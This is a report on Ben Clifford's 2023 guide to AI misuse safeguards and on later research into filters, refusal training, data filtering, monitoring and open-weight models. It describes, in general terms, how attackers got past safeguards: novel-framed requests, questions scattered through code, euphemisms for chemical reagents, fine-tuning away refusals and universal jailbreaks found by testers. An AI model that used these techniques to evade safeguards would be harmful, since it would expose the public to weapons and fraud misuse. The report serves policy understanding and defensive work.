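# Ben Clifford on preventing AI misuse, and his part in the International AI Safety Report

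## Ben Clifford's career and the institutions he worked for

Ben Clifford is a project manager and former startup founder who had moved into AI policy by late 2023. In December 2023 he published "Preventing AI Misuse: Current Techniques", a short guide for policymakers to the ways developers try to stop people from using AI to cause harm. He wrote it at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research and training organisation. He was also project manager of the international review of AI risks chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, now called the International AI Safety Report. Its first version came out in time for a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The review's secretariat was based in the UK government's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute.

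### The route into AI policy

Clifford took a BA in philosophy at the University of Warwick. According to his profile on the Effective Altruism Forum, he has been involved in effective altruism since 2011, when he started the Warwick chapter of Giving What We Can. Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and Giving What We Can asks people to pledge part of their income to effective charities. He later worked for Giving What We Can as a software developer and was an early employee of Founders Pledge, which asks entrepreneurs to commit some of the proceeds to charity when they sell their companies. He then started Tyve, a company that made software for giving to charity through one's employer. The only source for his job title of cofounder and chief executive is The Org's *Ben Clifford*, an undated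 entry in an online directory, though he writes in his Forum profile that he started and ran the business.

After Tyve he became a product manager at the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's central organisations. A product manager decides what software should do and for whom, and his forum comments from this period are mostly about this sort of work. For example, he explains how to hide a section of the homepage and recommends a practical book on interviewing users. The Org also credits him with a guidance platform for people early in their careers.

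GovAI's biography of him is shorter and names none of these organisations, but it is consistent with this account. It mentions a philosophy degree from Warwick, a startup, a period running sales teams, and product management. His forum profile is out of date and still lists the Centre for Effective Altruism as his employer.

The only explanation Clifford has given in public for turning to AI dates from spring 2023, when he had just finished AGI Safety Fundamentals, a course on AI alignment. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend. In *Thread* (2023), a forum post of 18 May, he asked other people who had taken the course what they had learnt and whether it had changed their plans. He answered in a comment that he had become "much more motivated to work on making AI go well", mainly because the course had made the problem more concrete. He added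 that he might simply have spent more time thinking about it, and that he found the effect hard to separate from "recent events", which he did not name. (OpenAI had released ChatGPT the previous November.) He also came away with a clearer sense of how underdeveloped alignment research was. The comment is decent evidence of why he wanted to work on AI, but it does not explain why he later wrote about misuse, a different problem in which the danger comes from the person using the system.

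He must have moved quickly, because according to GovAI he worked with the UK government on the AI Safety Summit while at GovAI, and the summit took place at Bletchley Park in early November 2023, less than six months after the forum thread.

GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* lists Clifford as a Research Scholar in May 2024, a one-year visiting position open to practitioners as well as researchers. Outsiders easily confuse this with GovAI's Seasonal Fellowship, a three-month programme for people new to the subject, which he did not hold according to that list. GovAI describes his focus as "practical projects to strengthen AI safety and governance", while the entries for most other scholars give a research topic.

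It is less clear who employed him for the government work. GovAI reports that it seconded staff to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, meaning that they remained GovAI employees while working inside the department. Clifford may have been one of them, but GovAI does not name the people it seconded, and his biography says only that he "worked with" the government. The Org lists him as project manager at the Institute and Research Scholar at GovAI at the same time, which fits a secondment and two part-time posts equally well.

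The January 2025 edition of the international report lists Clifford in its secretariat. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists nine secretariat members from the Institute, and he is not among them. No public source found from after early 2025 gives his current role.

Ben Clifford shares a surname with Matt Clifford, a much better-known man who was also involved with the 2023 Bletchley summit and the Institute. Matt Clifford, co-founder of the investment firm Entrepreneurs First, was the Prime Minister's Representative for the summit and led the UK's preparations for it, according to The Org's *Matt Clifford* entry. TIME later described him as vice-chair of the Institute's advisory board, and his website lists his current job as head of international affairs at the AI company Anthropic. References to "Clifford" in connection with the summit are almost always to him. Ben Clifford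 had a supporting role in the summit, and the details of his role are not public.

### The Centre for the Governance of AI

GovAI traces its mission back to 2016 and became an organisation separate from Oxford University in 2021. It produces research and advice for governments and companies, and trains people and helps place them in those institutions. It was small when Clifford was there. GovAI counted 25 staff in May 2024 and had spent $3.9 million in 2023, most of it on people. Its largest funder was Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with roots in effective altruism, so Clifford's move from one organisation in that movement to another was a smaller change than the difference in subject suggests.

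The Research Scholar programme hosted 13 people between the start of 2023 and spring 2024. From the first cohort, one went on to lead a team at the think tank Demos and another to head a workstream at RAND, the American research institute. Some scholars stay at GovAI, and its *Team* page now lists John Halstead, who studied misuse risks as a Research Scholar alongside Clifford, as director of research.

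GovAI was already working on misuse when Clifford took up the subject. In 2023 Markus Anderljung and Julian Hazell published a paper there on when the danger of misuse justifies restricting what AI systems can do. The same year, Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued that the risks of letting anyone download some highly capable models likely to arrive soon might outweigh the benefits. Clifford's guide is lighter than either. GovAI filed it under blog posts, separately from its research papers and formal policy advice, and his biography calls it an explainer.

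GovAI has grown since. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 17 researchers, up from 11 a year before, along with 11 new Research Scholars and a record 74 fellows in London and Washington. GovAI has also set up a threat-modelling team to work out how particular people might use particular AI capabilities to do harm. Alumni of its programmes that year went to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the AI Security Institute.

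### The AI Security Institute

The Institute began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, which ministers announced in April 2023 and backed with an initial £100 million. They renamed it and made it permanent at the time of the Bletchley summit. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) sets out its three functions: testing advanced AI systems, doing basic research on making them safe, and passing information between companies, governments and the public.

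The testing covers four areas. Staff measure how much a system could help someone commit a cyberattack or make a weapon. They study effects on society, such as manipulation and bias. They attack developers' protections, by hand or with automated tools, to find weaknesses. They also look for signs that a system could escape human control, for example by deceiving its operators or copying itself. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said bluntly that the protections of the time could not stop a determined person from misusing AI. Clifford's guide to the same protections came out a month later.

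According to its founding paper, the Institute would not regulate, certify any system as safe, or take responsibility for decisions to release one. It would, however, house the secretariat of the international report, which is why the report's project manager worked at a body for testing AI.

The AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, according to a note on its *Fourth progress report*. Nearly all sources about Clifford use the older name. The Institute had just over 30 researchers when that report came out, before the Seoul summit, and now says it has more than 100 technical staff. In July 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and moved responsibility for the Institute to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* fact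 sheet. Two months later, ministers announced in the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) that Leung, who had helped to build the Institute, would step back from her full-time post as its chief technology officer.

The Institute is now close to the Prime Minister but still has no power to make a company hand over a model. That limit mattered in September 2026, when the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from the Institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) recount in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. No rule prohibited this, and the Institute got its access back after 17 days.

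British observers favour different remedies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri would have the Institute rely less on early access and do more work that does not depend on American goodwill, such as helping British firms that check AI systems to become trusted suppliers. Members of Parliament have concentrated on the law. *Guardrails for growth*, published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, identifies ten gaps in the UK's arrangements, including the missing right of access to models, the lack of any power to halt a deployment, and weak safeguards for irreversible releases. The two proposals are compatible, but only closing these gaps would have changed the legal position in September.

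The government's plans lie somewhere in between. On 30 November Burnham read MPs part of a letter from the Institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. In that passage, transcribed in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), they warned that AI companies are using AI to build their next models, that there is evidence of this speeding up development, and that how far it will go is highly uncertain. The same day, in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the government promised that the Institute would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, and offered its expertise to other countries. It asked the companies to be transparent but announced no power to compel them. The £500 million mentioned in the announcement also has to pay for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils,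 so it is not the Institute's budget.

### The basic terms

The term "general-purpose AI" recurs throughout Clifford's work. It means AI that can do many kinds of task. A chatbot that drafts a letter, corrects a computer program and explains a tax rule is general-purpose, unlike a program that only plays chess. This breadth makes misuse hard to prevent, because the chemistry knowledge that helps a student can also help a poisoner.

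Misuse means that a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, as when a fraudster has a chatbot write a thousand convincing emails that appear to come from a victim's bank. If the same chatbot gives a patient wrong medical advice, the harm is an accident, though it may be worse. Most alignment research addresses a third case, in which a system might do damage while pursuing aims of its own.

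A safeguard is any measure meant to stop misuse, such as training a chatbot to refuse when someone asks how to make a nerve agent. Clifford's term for a safeguard is "misuse-prevention technique". A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should block. For example, a chatbot that has refused to give the recipe for a poison might give it when the user asks for a scene in a novel where a chemist explains it to an apprentice.

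The last two terms concern how people get access to a model. With API (application programming interface) access, they use the model over the internet while the developer keeps it on its own computers. A shop that puts an assistant on its website this way never has a copy of the model. Each customer's question goes to the developer's computers, and the answer comes back. The developer can therefore screen the questions, quickly add a safeguard, or close an account.

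An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves, are available for anyone to download and run. DeepSeek V4-Pro, from a Chinese company, is an example. Anyone with a copy can run it on private hardware, where the developer can't see how it is used, and the developer can't take the copy back. Open-weight models are also not far behind the best closed ones. In tests of hacking ability, the AI Security Institute found that DeepSeek V4-Pro and another recent open model performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Clifford's post uses the term "open-source" for what this report calls "open-weight".

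## The six ways of preventing misuse that Clifford described

GovAI published Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse* on its website on 17 December 2023, according to its list of posts. The guide is under 2,000 words long and contains no experiments or new data. GovAI notes at the top that its blog posts give their authors' views, not its own. Clifford thanks nine people for feedback, including Markus Anderljung and Julian Hazell, who wrote GovAI's 2023 paper on restricting AI capabilities.

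Governments were then starting to take an interest in testing models for dangerous capabilities, and Clifford begins by saying that testing only finds the problem. A developer must then either remove the capability or make it hard for users to apply. If a model has learnt virology but refuses to discuss it, somebody may still get the knowledge out, which can't happen if the model never learnt it. Of the six techniques, only dataset filtering clearly removes a capability. Fine-tuning could do either, though developers mostly use it to teach refusal. The other four leave the model as it is and work only while the developer controls the computers it runs on.

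Clifford also covers only measures that stop misuse from happening. In a footnote he excludes watermarking, which reduces the harm afterwards. A developer who watermarks a model's output alters it very slightly so that other people can later check that it came from AI. This doesn't prevent anyone from making a fake photograph, but it can help others recognise one. He thought watermarks were most promising for images and music. Text was harder because a mark has to survive editing without readers noticing it, and the prototypes of the time had limited success.

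### Fine-tuning

Clifford describes fine-tuning as the main way that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic reduce harmful output. After a model's main training and before its release, developers train it further on extra data. In the simplest version, the model learns to imitate good answers to a set of questions, including refusals of dangerous requests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people score the model's answers, and further training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A second AI model can do the scoring in place of people. Clifford's example is GPT-4, which OpenAI fine-tuned to reject requests for things like cyberattack instructions. As a side effect, the model also turns down some harmless requests.

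OpenAI has since changed what it trains its models to do. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show the problem with the older method using two prompts that ask for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model answered in full when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused when the wording was blunter. OpenAI had trained it to react to the user's apparent intent, which a user can disguise.

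The newer method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, judges the answer instead. During reinforcement learning, one grader scores each answer for safety (*s*) and another scores it for helpfulness (*h*), both between 0 and 1. The reward is the product, *h* × *s*. A detailed answer that seriously breaks the rules gets no reward, however helpful, because *s* is 0. A bare refusal is safe but gets a low *h*. For a borderline request, the model therefore gets the most reward from a general answer that leaves out the dangerous specifics, or from a refusal that gives a reason and suggests something safer.

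Yuan and colleagues tested this on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic, comparing two models that differed only in their safety training. The new method produced safer answers to requests that could have either a harmless or a harmful purpose, did about as well as the old one on plainly malicious requests, and made the model more helpful. This reduces the drawback Clifford named. The graders applied OpenAI's content rules, though, so a "safe" answer in this test is one that OpenAI permits.

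Another approach is to train for ability and safety separately. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training one version of Beam for general ability and another for safe behaviour, then using both as teachers for the final model.

### Input and output filters

Filters act while somebody is using the model. An input filter checks the request and can block it before the model answers, and an output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. Both are usually classifiers. Clifford lists several ways to build one: train it on examples already labelled harmful or benign, have people score real requests and outputs, or ask a language model to do the judging. Later in the post, he mentions that filters sometimes catch harmless content.

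The best-documented filters since then are Anthropic's. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what the model may and may not discuss. For example, recipes for mustard are allowed but recipes for mustard gas are not (Anthropic's 2025 summary for general readers, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers*). A language model without safety training then writes large numbers of allowed and forbidden requests and answers. Further steps translate and paraphrase these, or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. The researchers train two classifiers on the resulting text. One reads the user's request, and the other reads the answer as the model writes it. After each token (a word or piece of a word), the second classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the answer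 stops if the estimate crosses a threshold.

Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts, and the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and the computing needed to run the model rose by 23.7%. The system did less well in a public challenge that February. It held for five days, but by the end of the week one entrant had used a single method to get detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions. The entrants had two advantages that a real attacker would lack, because they could check with an automatic grader whether each answer was good enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

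A weakness of this design was that each classifier saw only half of the conversation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe attackers who scattered a forbidden question through a computer program for the model to reassemble, or had the model call chemical reagents "food flavorings". The researchers first tried an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. It was harder to fool but needed 50% more computing. They then put a classifier that needed less computing in front of it, so that only suspicious conversations reached the exchange classifier.

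In the final version, a linear probe does the first check. A language model computes a long series of internal numbers for each token it writes. The probe multiplies each of these by a weight learnt in training, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm. Since the model has already computed the numbers, the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token for a probe on one open-weight model, against roughly 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe checks every conversation and passes about 5.5% of them to the classifier. The decision on those combines the two scores, with slightly more weight on the probe's.

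| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Serious breaches per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

A serious breach here is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight test questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. The four rates are based on only 13, 2, 5 and 1 breaches, so the evidence for the fall in computing is much stronger than the evidence for the gain in security. Anthropic puts the extra computing for the final system at about 1% and reports an 87% drop in refusals from the system published in 2025, which had a refusal rate of 0.38%. The drop is only about a third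 when measured from the rebuilt version in the table, and the two intermediate designs refused less than the final system. In the paid testing programme, nobody found one method that defeated the final system on all eight questions, though outside specialists had done so against the third design with a lot of effort and automated tools.

Developers are increasingly advised to use filters that read both sides of a conversation. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) recommends that filters consider the whole conversation, because a user can spread a harmful request over several messages. It also recommends that developers treat filters as one layer of protection among several.

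### Rejection sampling

With rejection sampling, the system generates several answers to a request, a scoring model rates each one, for instance on potential harm, and the user sees only the highest-rated one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics involved, describes this as drawing *N* answers *y*₁ to *y*ₙ to a request *x* and returning the one with the highest score *r*(*x*, *y*ᵢ). This needs no further training of the model, but generating four answers takes about four times as much computing as generating one.

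Clifford's example is WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answered questions by searching the web, which is an odd choice for a guide to misuse. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) generated 4, 16 or 64 answers and picked one with a model trained on people's preferences, which were based on accuracy, coherence and usefulness. People preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time. Clifford does say that the aim was to make the model more helpful and accurate, but a method that improves answers for cooperative users may do little against hostile ones.

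Suppose that rejection sampling draws *N* answers, that each has a probability *p* of being harmful, independently of the others, and that the scorer never makes a mistake. The user then gets a harmful answer only when all *N* are harmful, which happens with probability *p*ᴺ. If 20% of answers are harmful and the system draws four, the probability is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. If a jailbreak raises the share of harmful answers to 99%, the probability becomes 0.99⁴, about 96%, and even with 64 answers it is about 53%. So rejection sampling is good at catching occasional lapses but works poorly against an attack that makes nearly every answer harmful. A scorer this accurate would be more useful as an output filter, which can block every answer when none is safe.

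Real scorers make mistakes, and drawing more answers can then make an unsafe result more likely. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, studied systems in which a safety model first discards the answers it judges unsafe and a reward model then picks the best of the rest. If 1% of all answers are unsafe but pass the safety model, and the reward model rates these above every safe answer, the chance of returning an unsafe one after drawing N answers is at least 1 − 0.99ᴺ. That is about 63% with 100 answers and 99% with 500.

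That is a worst case, and their experiment gave mixed results. They used 714 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers and generated up to 256 responses to each with a small open-weight model. With one reward model, the share of returned answers that were unsafe rose from 9.1% with a single response to 13.4% with 256. With another, it fell to 6.8%. The safety model and the responses were the same both times, so a developer who swaps the reward model, which judges quality, can make the system more or less safe without intending to.

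### System prompts

A system prompt consists of written instructions that the developer places before every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. The model processes them together with the user's messages. Clifford gives the example "ignore harmful requests" and refers to research indicating that lines like this reduce harmful output. He mentions no drawbacks. This is the easiest of the six techniques to change, because a developer can reword a system prompt in minutes without retraining the model.

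System prompts also depend on the model giving one piece of text priority over another, and many jailbreaks are text written to take that priority. Motivated users can get round both system prompts and filters, as the think tank CFG points out in its own guide to AI safety measures, because both are added to a model that has already been trained. System prompts can even help an attacker. Businesses that use a model through an API can often write their own, and in Anthropic's February 2025 challenge one of the most successful strategies was to set up a role-play, often through the system prompt. Since 2023, researchers seem to have published much less about system prompts than about classifiers or training data, and it is hard to say how much system prompts now contribute to preventing misuse.

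### Dataset filtering

Dataset filtering comes before any training. Developers run a classifier, often the same one they use for their filters, over the data and remove whatever it marks as harmful. Clifford gives the example of OpenAI, which removed sexual and violent content from the training data for its image generator DALL-E 3. The drawback he names is that a developer who finds a dangerous capability in a finished model can't filter it out without training the model again.

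Clifford gave filtering training data one short paragraph, and it now looks like the most important of the six techniques for open-weight models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some with text on biology that could be relevant to weapons and some without it. A program first searched every document for terms on a blocklist and let through the more than 90% that contained few or none. A small classifier could then select which of the remaining documents to drop. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and dropped everything the blocklist caught, about 8% of documents.

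The filtered models did no better than chance on one form of the test of this knowledge, and they lost no measurable ability in other subjects. They also substantially resisted relearning the knowledge through 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps or fewer. However, the models were small by current standards, and the test measured factual knowledge, which is only a proxy for the ability to make a weapon.

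The method leaves one large gap, because a filtered model can still use information supplied in its input. A model with a search tool, for example, could look up what it never learnt. O'Brien and colleagues closed this gap with circuit breaking, extra training that scrambles how a model processes harmful material internally. But none of their defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplying the text in the model's input.

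Filtering also has a drawback that Clifford does not mention. Harmful passages often appear in otherwise useful documents, so dropping a whole document discards useful material too. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) proposes filtering individual tokens instead. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) proposes steering unwanted knowledge into a reserved part of the network during training, then setting that part to zero. This copes better with documents that the classifier has mislabelled. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow kinds of behaviour.

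Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, alternated normal training on filtered text with steps that push the model away from the unwanted subject. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone.

Most leading developers do some basic filtering of training data, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, but O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none had published precise details of what they removed or how well it worked. Beam's developers report removing sexual content and personal information, and leave detection tailored to individual harms for future models.

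### Monitoring-based restrictions

Monitoring lets a developer respond to misuse by following what an account does over many conversations, while the other five techniques try to stop misuse in advance. Clifford's example is an imaginary user whose requests keep triggering an input filter. The developer flags the account as high-risk and then sends a warning, reduces its access for a while or bans it. Staff can also study the blocked attempts to find weaknesses in the other safeguards. Monitoring reduces users' privacy, although he says a company can produce reports on general patterns of misuse without its employees reading anyone's conversations.

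Companies now ban accounts on a large scale. Anthropic banned 11.4 million between January and June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), more than 16 times the 690,000 it reported for the same months a year earlier (Anthropic, 2025). Neither figure is a count of people misusing AI. The 2026 total includes bans for breaking the terms of service and for using Claude from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans after 398,000 appeals, or about 11% of appeals, compared with about 3% a year before. Clifford doesn't mention the drawback of wrongful bans, and nobody outside the company can tell how common they are, since only a small minority of banned users appealed.

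The companies' case reports are more informative about misuse itself. OpenAI (2025) reported disrupting over 40 networks since February 2024. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including a suspected Russian espionage campaign and a network of fake dating apps. Anthropic says it used what it learnt from each case to strengthen its safeguards, much as Clifford had suggested.

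These reports also show how people get round a ban. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, but the propagandists described in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) hid their location with VPNs. In one of Anthropic's cases, extortionists ran attacks for about three weeks using an AI access key stolen from a victim. Some groups also use several companies' models, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes, so a ban from one company disrupts only part of their operation. Companies try to compensate by sharing leads. A tip from WhatsApp started the investigation described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), and OpenAI then cut off a group in Cambodia that ran romance and investment frauds.

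### What the post leaves out

Clifford does not discuss unlearning, which means training a finished model to lose particular knowledge. This would avoid the problem he saw with dataset filtering, which comes too early to fix an existing model, but unlearning was not a dependable safeguard. In a 2025 review of the research, O'Brien and colleagues found that attackers could defeat the existing methods, that the methods often damaged a model's other abilities, and that it was hard to tell whether they had worked. Glarou and Jaggi also found that fine-tuning could quickly undo them.

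The more surprising omission is access limited to vetted users, under which a developer might offer a model's most dangerous abilities only to registered laboratories, for example. Anderljung and Hazell had listed control over who can use a model as a possible restriction in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, and both commented on Clifford's draft. He may have thought of it as a decision about release rather than a technique. Vetted access can also be combined with data filtering. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train a model on filtered data, keep the sensitive biology in a separate database, and connect the two only for users it trusts. They found that filtered models can use whatever text they are given, which is a weakness when anyone can supply the text but would make the model useful to a vaccine researcher with access to the database.

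## How reliable the techniques are, and whether dangerous models should be held back

In 2023 Clifford judged that none of the six techniques was fully reliable, and he suggested that developers might one day have to hold back dangerous models until the techniques improved. Experts can still break the safeguards on nearly every leading model, though breaking the best ones now takes hours or longer. Holding a model back does less good the sooner someone else releases a similar one.

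### The evidence in 2023

Clifford relied on three figures from other people's work. One was that researchers had undone the safety training of several models in Meta's open-weight Llama family for under $200. He doesn't name the study, but the figure matches an October 2023 paper in which Simon Lermen and colleagues removed the refusals from Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion parameters.

He also reports that OpenAI cut GPT-4's rule-breaking responses by 82%, but doesn't give the baseline, which was OpenAI's previous model, GPT-3.5. Because the figure is relative, it doesn't show how often GPT-4 still broke the rules. If GPT-3.5 had answered half of all forbidden requests, GPT-4 would have answered 9% of them, compared with 1.8% if GPT-3.5 had answered a tenth.

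Users jailbroke GPT-4 within 24 hours of its release, although OpenAI had spent six months on safety measures. This is compatible with the 82%, because an average over test requests is a poor guide to whether people will succeed if they keep trying different requests.

### Why a high block rate may not be enough

If a model's safeguards block each harmful attempt independently with probability *b*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts gets through is 1 − *b*ⁿ.

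| Share of attempts blocked | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 99.99% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Real attempts aren't independent. Attackers learn from refusals, so their later attempts are more likely to succeed. But a filter that catches a request once will probably catch it again, so repeating the same request helps less than the formula implies. Monitoring helps by reducing the number of attempts, *n*. If a developer bans an account after ten blocked requests, an attacker facing a 99% block rate has less than a 10% chance of getting through before having to open another account.

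How much this matters depends on the harm. If one fraudulent email in a hundred gets past the safeguards, they have still prevented most of the damage. Clifford was worried about cases like a biological weapon, where one success might be enough.

Block rates also mean almost nothing once somebody finds a universal jailbreak, a method that works on a wide range of forbidden requests to the same model. Testers therefore often measure how long an expert takes to find one.

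### How long safeguards hold

The UK AI Security Institute has published the most useful measurements. By December 2025, when its *Frontier AI Trends Report* came out, its staff had found universal jailbreaks for every system they had tested. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

The time needed had risen sharply, however. The Institute compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests related to biological weapons. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes and the second in just over seven hours. The Institute expects a novice would need far longer. The comparison covers only two systems, and it measures whether the model complied, not whether a novice could have used the answer.

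Progress was also uneven. Biological misuse is among the best-defended areas, and testers often found it much easier to break the safeguards for other subjects. Jailbreaks that were already widely available still worked on some recent systems. More capable models weren't reliably better protected. In data from a public attack competition, differences in capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness. UK AISI attributes the variation mostly to how much effort companies put into their defences. If so, developers can't expect the problem Clifford described to go away as models improve.

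Results from 2026 are consistent with this. The Institute's team got hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a *New York Times* article in The Star from that May. Anthropic's Fable 5 withstood attacks for longer. Before its release in June, the company, the Institute, the US government and private testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking it without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic expects somebody will eventually find one. The total covers many people's work, so it isn't directly comparable with one expert's seven hours, but it is still a large increase from GPT-4's single day.

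### Why open weights defeat most safeguards

People who use a model through an API can try to evade its filters and monitoring but can't switch them off. Once the weights are public, whoever runs the model can leave out the filters, system prompts and rejection sampling, because these are separate from the weights.

Refusal training is built into a model's parameters, but anyone who has a copy can undo it with more training, and the developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. Data filtering is harder to undo, but in late 2025 UK AISI still considered the evidence for it early.

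API access only helps if the developer uses the control it provides. In its tests, the Institute got past the safeguards on open-weight models about as quickly as those on closed models from companies with weak defences.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, also measured how soon open models reach the abilities of closed ones. On 70 short hacking tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. Staff also had the models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks and did worse on the network. Safeguards hardly interfered with the testing of either open model.

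The Institute bases its estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap on this. It treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. Those results also don't show whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going. The estimate covers only hacking, and it doesn't show that open models will match the unusually large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Later results for another Chinese open model fit the same range, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

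### The argument for holding models back

Clifford's argument has three premises and a tentative conclusion:

1. Future models may become capable enough to help with extreme harm, such as planning and carrying out a biological attack.
2. A single case of misuse could then eventually be catastrophic.
3. The techniques for preventing misuse are unreliable.
4. So perhaps developers should not release such models until the techniques are better.

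He calls this "one possible implication" and applies it only to models with "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", which he doesn't define. He thought the benefits of 2023's models probably outweighed their harms. He attributed this partly to safeguards, but in large part to the models' limits, such as GPT-4 making too many factual mistakes to be very good at cyberattacks. He also suggested that some safeguards might block too much harmless content to be worthwhile.

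Clifford also concludes that if unreliable safeguards could one day be the reason for delaying a model, work on better safeguards would speed up innovation as well as reduce harm. This argument should appeal to people who dislike restrictions.

The first premise is much stronger now than when he wrote. In one experiment UK AISI describes, people without a scientific background tried to write a laboratory procedure for recovering a virus. Those who used leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a workable one, compared with those who had only the internet. A workable procedure is still a long way from a weapon. The evidence on hacking is more direct, since in 2025 UK AISI tested the first model able to complete a hacking task that normally requires more than ten years' experience.

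The second premise leaves out some steps. In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell divide misuse into three steps: someone obtains the capabilities, uses them to cause harm, and then faces the consequences. AI is often only one of the capabilities needed. They point out that the design for a new toxin is dangerous only if somebody can make and distribute it, and governments already control many of the ingredients. Even a successful jailbreak may therefore cause no harm. This is less reassuring for cyberattacks, which need few physical materials.

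The evidence for the third premise is good, but unreliable safeguards don't by themselves justify withholding a model. In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell prefer measures that act later in the chain leading to harm, such as stopping fake images from spreading, because restricting a capability usually blocks good uses too. They think restrictions are most warranted when some or all of three conditions hold: the potential harm is especially large, other approaches don't work well enough alone, and the capability can be restricted in a targeted way. Clifford makes a case for the first condition. On the second, he shows that safeguards on the model often fail, but he doesn't consider whether measures outside it, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, would be enough.

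Withholding a model from everyone also does badly on the third condition. Anderljung and Hazell think developers should sometimes keep a high-risk model behind an API instead of publishing its weights, and would consider stopping release or development altogether only in more extreme cases. Clifford doesn't distinguish between these options in his conclusion. "Release" could mean publishing the weights, opening an API to the public, or giving access to a few vetted laboratories, and the case against publishing the weights is far stronger than against the other two.

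Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, whose 2023 paper Clifford cites in a footnote, limit their argument to publishing a model's weights. They accept that open release has brought large benefits, including faster innovation, outside scrutiny and less concentration of power, but they think the risks of some highly capable models may be extreme enough that developers should not publish the weights, at least at first, and should seek the same benefits in other ways. An API can't provide all of these benefits. UK AISI notes that people can run open models without sending data to the developer, that the developer can't withdraw them, and that some safety research is impossible without the weights.

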